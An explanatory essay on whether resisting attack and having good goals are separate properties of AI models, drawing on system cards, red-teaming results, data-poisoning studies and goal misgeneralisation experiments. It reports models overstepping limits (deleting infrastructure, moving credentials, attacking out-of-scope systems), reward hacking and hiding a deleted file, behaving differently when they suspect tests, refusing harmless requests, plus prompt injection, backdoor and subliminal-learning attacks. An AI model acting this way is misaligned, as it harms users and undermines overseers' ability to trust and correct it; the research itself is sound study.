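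If a model becomes both more resistant to attack and less prone to misbehave on its own, that is weak evidence that the two are one property. AI developers usually work on both problems at the same time, so both could improve even if they are separate. A model that gets better at one and worse at the other is stronger evidence that they are separate, provided the tests are accurate enough to detect both changes.

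### Teaching a model whose instructions count

In mishap A, the email assistant obeyed a stranger because it treated text in a message as an order. One remedy is to train the model to rank instructions by their source. In OpenAI's scheme, the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text in an email or on a web page cannot redirect the model beyond what the user asked for. OpenAI calls a user's attempt to override the developer "direct" prompt injection, which resembles a jailbreak. It calls the attack "indirect" when the instructions are in outside material, as in mishap A.

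To teach this ranking, OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how GPT-Red sends a message, observes the response and tries again until it reaches a goal such as stealing data. GPT-Red learns alongside a set of defending models and earns reward for causing a genuine failure. The defenders earn reward for resisting and also for finishing their original tasks, because otherwise they could resist every attack by doing nothing. OpenAI reports that on scenarios outside GPT-Red's training, it succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers.

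GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI previewed in June 2026, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct attacks, it failed a sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier. Its scores for general ability and for refusing harmless requests did not change.

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted attack better but seems to have behaved worse when nobody was attacking it, which suggests that resisting attack and having good goals are separate properties. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested. METR tried to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, so METR did not regard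 any of its figures as a robust measurement. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, cites OpenAI's system card as showing that GPT-5.6 Sol took actions its users had not authorised more often than GPT-5.5 did. These included deleting infrastructure and moving credentials.

OpenAI attributed the unauthorised actions to greater persistence. That may help explain how a model could resist attacks and still take such actions, since a model that keeps to its task when outsiders try to divert it may also push past other obstacles. GPT-Red's training could have contributed to this persistence because it rewards defenders for finishing the task, but the persistence could just as easily come from training on long coding jobs.

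The improvement against attackers was narrower than the sixfold figure suggests. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a prompt injection benchmark on which attackers with 15 attempts beat GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time, against 20.8% for GPT-5.5. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of 15 would have succeeded 1 − 0.969¹⁵ = 38% of the time. The observed rate is lower, probably because nearly every attack failed in some scenarios while attacks succeeded quickly in others. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also describes low failure rates against attacks in chat and higher ones against attacks through tools and outside content. Resistance to attack is therefore not a single ability either, and a developer can improve it against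 one route while barely changing it against another.

### The GPT-6 models with and without an attacker

OpenAI's system cards are useful for this question because the company tests robustness and alignment separately. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with its more capable successor. Only the first two of the six rows below involve an attacker.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
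|---|---|---|
| Refuses jailbreaks that seek high-risk biological help | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Gives in to hidden instructions within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Tries to get round a warning or a block | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a system outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misconduct flags in 54,218 coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

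The test behind the 5.8% figure exaggerates the gap between the two generations, because OpenAI built it from prompts that attacking models had designed to beat earlier GPT models. To check that GPT-6 Astra had not merely learned to recognise the attacks in its training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker not used in that training.

The test in the fourth row gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target in the surrounding infrastructure. Breaking into that target would produce an answer but was not part of the exercise. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the easier target and solved 1.3% of the exercises legitimately.

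Everything in the table improved together, as would be expected if resisting attack and having good goals were the same property. But OpenAI had both introduced new training against jailbreaks and changed its training data and grading to improve alignment. Because it made these changes at once, the comparison cannot show whether either alone would have improved both jailbreak resistance and alignment.

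Other results for the same model suggest that the two are separate. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranking instructions. Yet when the UK AI Security Institute gave it difficult simulated hacking exercises, it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, although no attacker had misled it. In some of these runs it tried to insert malicious code into other people's software. The exercise rules did not mention internet access, and when the institute revised them to rule it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. Much of the misconduct therefore depended on what the model thought was allowed. The institute also warned that the model often considered whether the setting was simulated, so it might act differently in a real one.

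The two groups of tests also overlap. In one test, an agent doing a browsing task finds a message board where other agents have apparently left instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI reports this test under alignment, though its form closely resembles indirect prompt injection. OpenAI also says its alignment training teaches resistance to prompt injection, even though its document puts the two subjects under separate headings.

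A later card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers an October update of two cheaper models that the company had introduced in September. Cross (2026) gives figures for prompt injection in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The Chinese journalist Bao covers the whole card in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, and reports the same figures along with how often each model got round a restriction in its environment.

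| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Resists attempts to override higher-ranking instructions | 99.99% | 99.79% |
| Resists hidden instructions in outside material | 97.13% | 95.80% |
| Gets round a restriction | 28% | 15.9% |

GPT-6 Sol resisted both kinds of attack better than GPT-6 Luna but got round restrictions nearly twice as often. This is hard to explain if resistance and good conduct are the same thing. However, Luna's lower capability could also explain the result, since it may sometimes have failed to find a way round the restrictions.

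Bao also reports that the models sometimes mistook the barriers in an alignment test for prompt injection attacks. A notice that access is denied reaches a model as text from outside, and a model that has learned to distrust such text might disregard a genuine notice. At the firm, an assistant might ignore a colleague's note saying "do not delete, needed for the audit" because it had learned not to follow instructions in emails. An engineer who saw only that the message had been deleted would suspect the assistant's goals, even though the assistant ignored the note because of a defence against attackers.

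In November, the two properties diverged again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that the new models' alignment was mostly similar to GPT-6 Astra's, but that they were less resistant to jailbreaks.

### Four comparisons from Anthropic

Anthropic also reports prompt injection results separately from its alignment assessment, which relies heavily on an automated audit of a model's behavior across many test situations. Four of its 2026 releases allow a rough comparison of the two.

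| New model | Compared with | Resistance to prompt injection | Alignment assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Better | Better on most measures |
| Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Better | About the same |
| Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Better | Better |
| Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 | Better | Slightly worse |

Resistance to prompt injection improved with each new model, but alignment did not. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external prompt injection benchmark, while its behaviour was roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the system card, found that attackers who adapted their methods to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Mythos 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

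Mythos 5.1 comes closest to a clear separation between resisting attack and having good goals. Anthropic called it its most robust model so far on the outside benchmark, but slightly worse than Opus 5 in overall misaligned behaviour. Both differences may be small. Opus 5 gave in to attackers only 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, which left little room to improve, and a slight change in an audit score could also come from the choice of test situations.

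Anthropic's two measures are not fully independent either. In its announcement of Mythos 5, Anthropic counts cooperation with a user's misuse as misaligned behaviour, alongside deception. A model that becomes easier to jailbreak could therefore get a worse alignment score even if it behaves the same towards honest users. This overlap should make the two measures move together more than the underlying properties do, so the cases in which they moved apart are stronger evidence that the two properties are separate.

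### Comparisons between companies

Developers choose their own tests, so a comparison by an outsider is a useful check. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It tests models from many developers for both misconduct and resistance to attack. Its main measure of misconduct is reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the job. The test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. Gray Swan regards cheating on low-stakes tasks as a sign of larger problems when the stakes are high (Cawley, 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*).

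The models that best resisted prompt injection were not the ones that cheated least. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted prompt injection best, with attacks succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts. But the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, with GPT-6.2 Astra lowest at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

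The two tests agreed much better on the worst performers. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL gave in to 94.3% of prompt injection attempts within 15 attacks, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%. Models from both companies were also among the worst for reward hacking. Across all the models, the two properties probably rise together, mainly because some developers do more safety training of every kind. Among developers who do a lot of it, though, success at one seems a poor guide to success at the other.

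### Defences around the model

A developer can also put defences around a model without changing it. Classifiers, which are smaller models trained to recognise harmful content, can screen its inputs and outputs. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) describes several such defences at OpenAI. Classifiers check a response while the model is producing it, a more capable model may review a high-risk request before the user gets an answer, and the company looks for patterns of misuse across accounts.

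Limits on permissions work even if the model has been fooled. In one trial, OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack an AI-run vending machine, built by Andon Labs, in OpenAI's office. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-Red got the machine's agent to offer a $100 item for $0.50 and to cancel another customer's order. The machine allowed no price below $0.50, and that limit still held after the agent was fooled, but it was much too low to protect the owner. A minimum tied to each item's cost would have prevented most of the loss, even if the agent were just as easy to deceive.

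Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 show the effect of outer defences most clearly, because they are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected partners and put Fable 5 on general sale with extra safeguards. Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that if a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user can see the switch. Anthropic expected the two products to be about equally aligned because they share a model. So a company can change how well a product resists misuse without changing the model's goals.

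This shows only that the robustness of a *system* can vary separately from the goals of the model inside it, which the boundary between model and system already suggested. Someone who thinks that a jailbreak reveals bad goals can reply that Fable 5's classifiers hide the fault without removing it. If the classifiers were switched off, the model would be as easy to jailbreak as Mythos 5.

Measures outside the model can also improve its conduct when no attacker is present. OpenAI tested its models in office tasks with and without a written policy that told them when to ask the user for approval. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% without changing its trained parameters. For GPT-6 Astra, it cut the rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and data leaks did not become less frequent. A defence that works without changing the model therefore doesn't prove that robustness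 has nothing to do with goals, because the same reasoning would prove that alignment has nothing to do with goals.

Outer defences can also block harmless requests and require more computation. The testing organisation SecureBio sent GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, biological requests that it should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. The model refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from about 1%. OpenAI also acknowledges a "significant compute cost" for monitoring GPT-6 Astra for misalignment whenever it uses tools. *Behold Mythos!* notes Anthropic's warning that Fable 5's precautions are imperfect and could inappropriately hinder its performance.

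Attackers who adapt to a defence often get past it eventually, and Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. People may also disagree about whether a defence has failed. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was not real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

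These defences also depend on who runs the model. A company that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, has to supply its own filters and limits. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told reporters that such a company would want to know that the model has reasonable alignment built in.

### An experiment that would separate them

The comparisons so far favour the view that resisting attack and having good goals are different properties, since resistance has improved while alignment stayed flat or declined, and has declined while alignment barely changed. But they all involve finished models that differ in size, data and training, and the tests of conduct are also weakened because models increasingly recognise that they are being tested. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test would seem better aligned even if it had only become better at recognising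 tests. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it in 41.1% of its samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

A better experiment would start with four copies of one partly trained model and give each the same amount of further training:

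1. ordinary tasks only
2. ordinary tasks plus attacks of the kind GPT-Red produces
3. ordinary tasks plus penalties for cheating and overstepping, with no attacks
4. ordinary tasks plus both

Researchers would then run two sets of tests. In one, an attacker tries to mislead a model that has nothing to gain by misbehaving. In the other, there is no attacker, but the model could do better on its task by breaking a rule. Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the rates at which the first three copies break rules in the second set. The spillover from attack training to conduct is

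S = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ − m₃)

The numerator is the improvement in conduct from training against attacks, and the denominator is the improvement from training on conduct itself. Suppose the first copy breaks rules in 40% of runs and the third in 10%. If the copy trained against attacks breaks them in 37%, then S = 3/30 = 0.1, and the properties are largely separate. A rate of 13% would give S = 27/30 = 0.9, which would mean that training against attacks improves conduct nearly as much as training on conduct does. The same calculation on the first set of tests would give the spillover in the other direction, which could be different. The fourth copy would show whether the two kinds of training interfere with each other, as the misread barriers suggest they might.

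A stricter version would set the goal in advance. Researchers could first train some copies to pursue an empty inbox, as in mishap C, and others to look after the mail, then train half of each group to resist hostile messages. If the attacks stopped working on the copies that pursue an empty inbox, but those copies kept deleting mail at the same rate, the training would have improved resistance without changing the bad goal.

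The researchers would have to repeat the training several times, because the same recipe can produce models that behave differently. They would also have to count refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would pass both sets of tests. OpenAI suspects that some of GPT-6 Luna's high scores against jailbreaks reflect a general tendency to refuse.

A value of S near 0.5 would be the hardest to interpret. It might mean that the two properties share a component, such as the ability to keep track of who has authorised what. An assistant needs this ability both to ignore a stranger's order to forward the invoices and to realise that nobody told it to delete the mail.

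## Whether tampered training data is an outside hazard or the model's own fault

The attacks in those comparisons all targeted a finished model, whereas data poisoning happens during training. By the time the model misbehaves, the attacker may no longer be involved, and the cause is in the model's own parameters.

Suppose the supplier of the firm's email assistant trains its language model partly on text from the public web. In March, somebody plants misleading pages on the web. In June, the supplier collects them along with billions of others, and training adjusts the model's parameters to fit them all. In September, the firm starts using the assistant, which handles the mail correctly. In November, a message containing a certain phrase arrives, and the assistant sends the firm's invoices to a stranger.

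In March the hazard was outside the model, which did not exist yet. By September the pages had already shaped the assistant, so removing them from the web would not have made it any safer. The attacker may not need to send the November message. If the phrase is an ordinary one, such as "year-end audit", an honest accountant could set off the leak by using it.

### Faults in development and faults in use

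Avižienis and colleagues divide a system's life into development, which lasts until the system passes its acceptance tests, and use, which begins when it starts to serve its users. They count a fault as external only if it arises during use, so a fault introduced during development is internal, even if someone put it there maliciously. Their examples of malicious development faults include trapdoors, which are hidden ways into a system, and logic bombs, which do nothing until a set condition occurs. The assistant's backdoor is much like a logic bomb, so it falls outside their definition of robustness, which covers only external faults.

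The November message was what Avižienis and colleagues call an "activation pattern", an input that makes a dormant fault active. If the attacker sent the phrase, the message was also an external, malicious fault, and the incident involved one internal fault and one external one. If the accountant sent it, the only malicious fault was the internal one.

The answer changes again if the assessor examines the supplier's training process, which is also a system. It takes in text and produces models, and it was already in use in June.

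| What the assessor examines | When | Where the trouble lies |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's training process | June | Outside, in the pages it takes in |
| The finished model | September | Inside, in the parameters |
| The finished model as the attacker's message arrives | November | In both the message and the parameters |

Sun and colleagues, by contrast, place training data within the model's scope, so they would count the pages as part of the model once the supplier trained on them.

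Many models also keep changing after release. Avižienis and colleagues count every modification of a working system as maintenance, and maintenance as part of development. If the firm trained its assistant further on its own mail, and a disgruntled clerk slipped in bad examples, the result would be a development fault even though the assistant was already in service.

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues instead classed backdoors as a monitoring problem, because a model with a backdoor behaves correctly in almost every situation, so somebody has to look for the fault. Their example is a face recognition system that controls entry to a building and admits anyone who wears a particular piece of jewellery. But they classed the defence of models that keep learning after release as a robustness problem. The same tampered message would then be a monitoring problem if the model learned from it before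 release, and a robustness problem if it did so afterwards.

### How much tampered data it takes

For years researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data to poison a model. Large models learn from so much text that even a tiny share would be more than an attacker could practically plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

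Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 tampered documents into the training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but did not work with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (fragments of words), or 0.00016%.

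This is good evidence that a small outside cause can give a model a lasting property, but weaker evidence that the property can be a dangerous one. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the backdoor's output because they could measure it without further training, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

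In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They trained models of three sizes on text that included 0.1% poisoned data, written to plant a backdoor meant to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. They gave each prompt to the agent 32 times and counted an attack as successful if the command appeared at least once.

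| Model size (parameters) | Trigger that occurs in ordinary requests | Unusual trigger that an attacker must supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Models trained without the tampered text never produced the command. The backdoored models almost never produced it without the trigger, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary ability tests, so a buyer who checked only those tests would not have noticed the backdoor. In the middle column, the user's own request activates the fault, as in the case of the honest accountant. An assessor who looked only at that moment would find no attacker and no suspicious input.

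Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but the largest model they trained was small by current standards, and the planted behaviour was a single fixed command. It is still unknown whether an attacker could plant a more flexible behaviour, such as adding subtle flaws to any program the agent writes.

The trend with size also depends on what the attacker plants. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models that learned from tampered public discussions to favour one of two named entities. Further training on clean examples removed more of this bias from larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. One possible reason the trend differs for backdoors is that a general preference affects many ordinary answers, so clean training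 has many chances to change it. A backdoor affects answers only when its trigger appears, and clean training data may never contain that trigger.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Emergent misalignment is closer to a harmful goal than a backdoor that prints gibberish, which is only a defect in the model. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of computer programs with security flaws. Afterwards the model gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, and expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. The training examples contained no statements of this kind.

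*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not arise when the examples presented the insecure code as educational, or when the code was secure. So the effect seems to have depended on the context in which the model supplied insecure code, as well as on the code itself.

The best-known figure for the effect is also the one that makes it look strongest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked for showing interesting behaviour, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

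Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences. The secure-code copies served as controls, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's good behaviour a little. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code described ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described a confrontation with a gun.

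GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open-weight models did so consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment appeared after the models had learned most of the task. In five of the seven training runs that produced it, stopping early would have prevented it and kept at least 90% of the skill. This makes emergent misalignment look more like an avoidable side effect of training too long than an inevitable result of bad data, although the two most affected open-weight models were also the largest in the study.

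*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) urges more caution. In its experiments, a difference in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once. When the lengths were evened out, the models could again go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. In November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still called it an open question why narrow training has such broad effects.

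One leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model had already learned to imitate. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activity of OpenAI models before and after such training. It found several patterns of activity, called features, associated with misaligned characters. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect.

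Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of similar features in four open-weight models. By strengthening individual features, they got aligned models to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for matches to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This doesn't prove that those stories created the features, but if they did, the outside cause was ordinary fiction and commentary that nobody wrote to sabotage a model.

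Intent is therefore a poor guide to whether the hazard is outside the model or the model's own fault. A supplier might collect insecure programs in good faith, perhaps to teach a model to recognise them, and training on them could produce the same misaligned assistant as if a saboteur had added them.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written, which gives faults another way in. In the effect known as subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the design, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025:

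1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any output that contains anything but numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it chooses cats more often than before.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on traits more worrying than a taste for cats. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, which is a simple backdoor. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's. In another experiment, the teacher tended to cheat at chess by hacking the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to hack 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same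 model before training.

The student can pick up misalignment without training on anything the teacher wrote. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher only rates how likely it would have been to choose each word. Misalignment passed to the student more strongly this way than when the student copied the teacher's answers. A developer who checked every word of the training text would have found nothing wrong with it.

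Researchers disagree about how far this threatens real systems. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile and depended on training a small add-on of the right size while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and it usually weakened or vanished if the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), however, reports the effect in a small model with all the parameters trained. It also reports the effect between models with different starting parameters, training data and architectures, where earlier experiments with number lists had mostly failed to find it.

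The transfer between unlike models was much weaker, though. In one family of small models, 97% of students with the same starting model as their teacher came to favour the teacher's animal more than any student in a comparison group did. Among those students, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student had different starting parameters and had read their training text in a different order, only 19% of students passed that test, and their median rise was 0.8 points. The risk therefore looks greatest when a developer uses one version of a model to train another. In that case the hazard comes from outside the student only in the sense that the teacher is a separate version of the same model.

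### Classification by origin and by present state

The assistant's backdoor began as a failure of robustness in the supplier's training process, which did not withstand an external hazard in June. By September the backdoor was a fault in the model itself, and its presence no longer depended on the attacker. These descriptions don't conflict, because they apply to different systems at different times.

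*Pragmatic AI Safety* sorts hazards by their source, but its definition does not settle whether the source of a backdoor is the person who planted it or the parameters that now contain it.

Classification by present state doesn't settle whether a model's fault is also a failure of alignment, which in the same post requires a wrong goal. GPT-4o arguably had a wrong goal after training on insecure code, since it was hostile across many subjects. A model that prints gibberish after a trigger does not have one. The assistant that leaks invoices on cue is harder to classify. It acts for the attacker when the phrase appears and for the firm otherwise, so one could describe it as having a second goal or merely a planted reflex.

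Someone might argue that the origin of bad training data should not matter once training is over. Suppose two suppliers have models with identical parameters, but a saboteur planted bad text in one supplier's data and the other supplier gathered the same text by accident. No test of the models could tell them apart, and the same repair would work on both.

The risk to a customer could still differ. If the phrase "year-end audit" became a trigger by accident, it causes trouble only when it happens to appear in the mail. A saboteur who knows the phrase can send it as often as they like. In the risk equation, the two models are equally vulnerable, but their customers face different numbers of hostile messages. Origin matters less for emergent misalignment, which needs no trigger and gives an outsider no special way to set it off.

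### Cleaning the data and repairing the model

A supplier that classifies the problem by origin will try to keep bad data out. It can prefer trusted sources, record where each document came from and screen the collection before training. How well screening works depends on whether an attack needs a certain number of documents or a certain share of the data. If the number matters and an attacker has planted 1,000 documents, the filter must catch 90% of them to leave only 100, the number that failed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. If the attacker has planted 10,000, it must catch 99%. Adding clean text would not help, since the number of tampered documents would stay the same.

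Dilution might help against other attacks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that whether a model acquired a hidden preference depended on the share of tampered examples. None of the 11 data filters and similar defences they tried reliably removed the preference. They recommend checking where data came from and auditing the finished model as well.

Other preventive measures change how the model learns rather than the data it learns from. Schreiber and Goldstein made GPT-4o learn in smaller steps, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. They did this instead of stopping the training early because OpenAI does not give outsiders access to the model's intermediate versions. For subliminal learning, the results of Askin and colleagues suggest that a developer should check the teacher before using it, since even clean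 text can pass on the teacher's traits.

None of this helps a model already in service. If the problem is classified by the model's present state, the natural response is to find and remove the fault. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's internal activity and in training text the model has memorised. The tool needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor, but it needs the model's files, so a customer with only online access cannot use it. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same output and could miss one whose effects vary.

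Misalignment without a trigger is easier to notice and can be easy to reduce. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour by training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples. Askin and colleagues found that the examples did not have to match the subject or task that had caused the misalignment.

But a repair may hide a fault without removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three remedies that developers use in practice. All three made misalignment less frequent, but some of the remaining misalignment appeared only in particular contexts, including some harmless ones. A model repaired in this way resembles one with a planted backdoor even though nobody attacked it, so hidden behaviour alone is not proof of sabotage.

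The supplier needs to repair the firm's assistant, because cleaning the data alone would leave the firm with a faulty assistant in November. It also needs to change how it collects data, or its next model may learn from the same pages.

The firm is in a weaker position, because it bought a finished model and has probably never seen the training data. Avižienis and colleagues warn that purchased components can contain faults the buyer doesn't know about. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear altered a downloadable model so that it reliably wrote programs an attacker could take over. This took her about an hour and cost less than $100. Anyone who downloaded such a copy would be using a model with a fault that neither they nor the original developer introduced.

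The firm can limit the damage. Hu and colleagues consider this the more practical defence because nobody can guarantee clean data. Whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually take a harmful action, and other software or a person can check actions before they happen. Requiring the clerk's approval, which might have stopped mishap A, would probably have worked in November too, whether the backdoor came from a saboteur or from careless data collection.

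## Whether failure in an unfamiliar situation belongs to the surroundings, the model's skill or its goals

In mishap B, a customer wrote dates as week numbers, which led the email assistant to book the wrong day. No attacker or poisoned web page was involved, so the firm could blame the customer's unusual habit, the assistant's poor grasp of dates, or whatever goal the assistant was pursuing when it made the booking.

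### Rare events and competent errors

Hendrycks and colleagues place rare events under robustness because a system can have the right objective and still meet a situation its training did not cover. They doubt that commercial incentives will solve the problem, because these reward making a system partly robust but seldom preparing it for events outside past experience. Matching human performance would not be enough, since the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic showed that even groups of people struggle with such events. Most of their suggested remedies widen a system's experience, for example by simulating unusual situations or letting a model adapt while in use.

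The same part of the paper also covers "competent errors", in which an agent carries out the wrong routine well. Its example is a digital assistant that knows how to pay for a flight by credit card but chooses the wrong destination. If the assistant misread the request, this is much like mishap B. But if it was aiming at something else, such as the cheapest fare, the case seems to belong under alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues warn in their section on alignment that a system may in practice pursue a different objective from the one its developers wrote down, citing the same earlier work as they do for competent errors. They also describe a robustness problem causing an alignment problem when they write in their conclusion that Black Swans could make a system "misgeneralize and pursue incorrect goals", even if its developers had managed to create aligned objectives.

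Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated two outcomes that earlier research on distribution shift had mostly treated as one. A system may lose its skill and do nothing sensible, or it may keep its skill and use it to pursue the wrong goal, which is goal misgeneralisation. Both count as errors in the shift loss defined earlier, so that measure does not distinguish them.

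### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the second outcome with CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced the game to test how well agents handle levels they have not seen. In every level, the character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The levels otherwise vary widely.

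Langosco and colleagues trained agents on this game by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

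The reward was correct throughout, since no agent ever earned anything just for moving right. But in training, moving right always led to the coin, so an agent could not learn from the rewards whether the goal was to move right or to reach the coin.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment while testing their own company's remedy. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 others, where it got the coin 59.13% of the time. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got the coin 55.50% of the time, because the coin often lay in its path. Without that comparison, the trained agent could have passed for one that was pursuing the coin a bit clumsily. Its extra 3.63 percentage points may only show that it was better at staying alive. In one level, it had passed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with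 the coin in plain view behind it.

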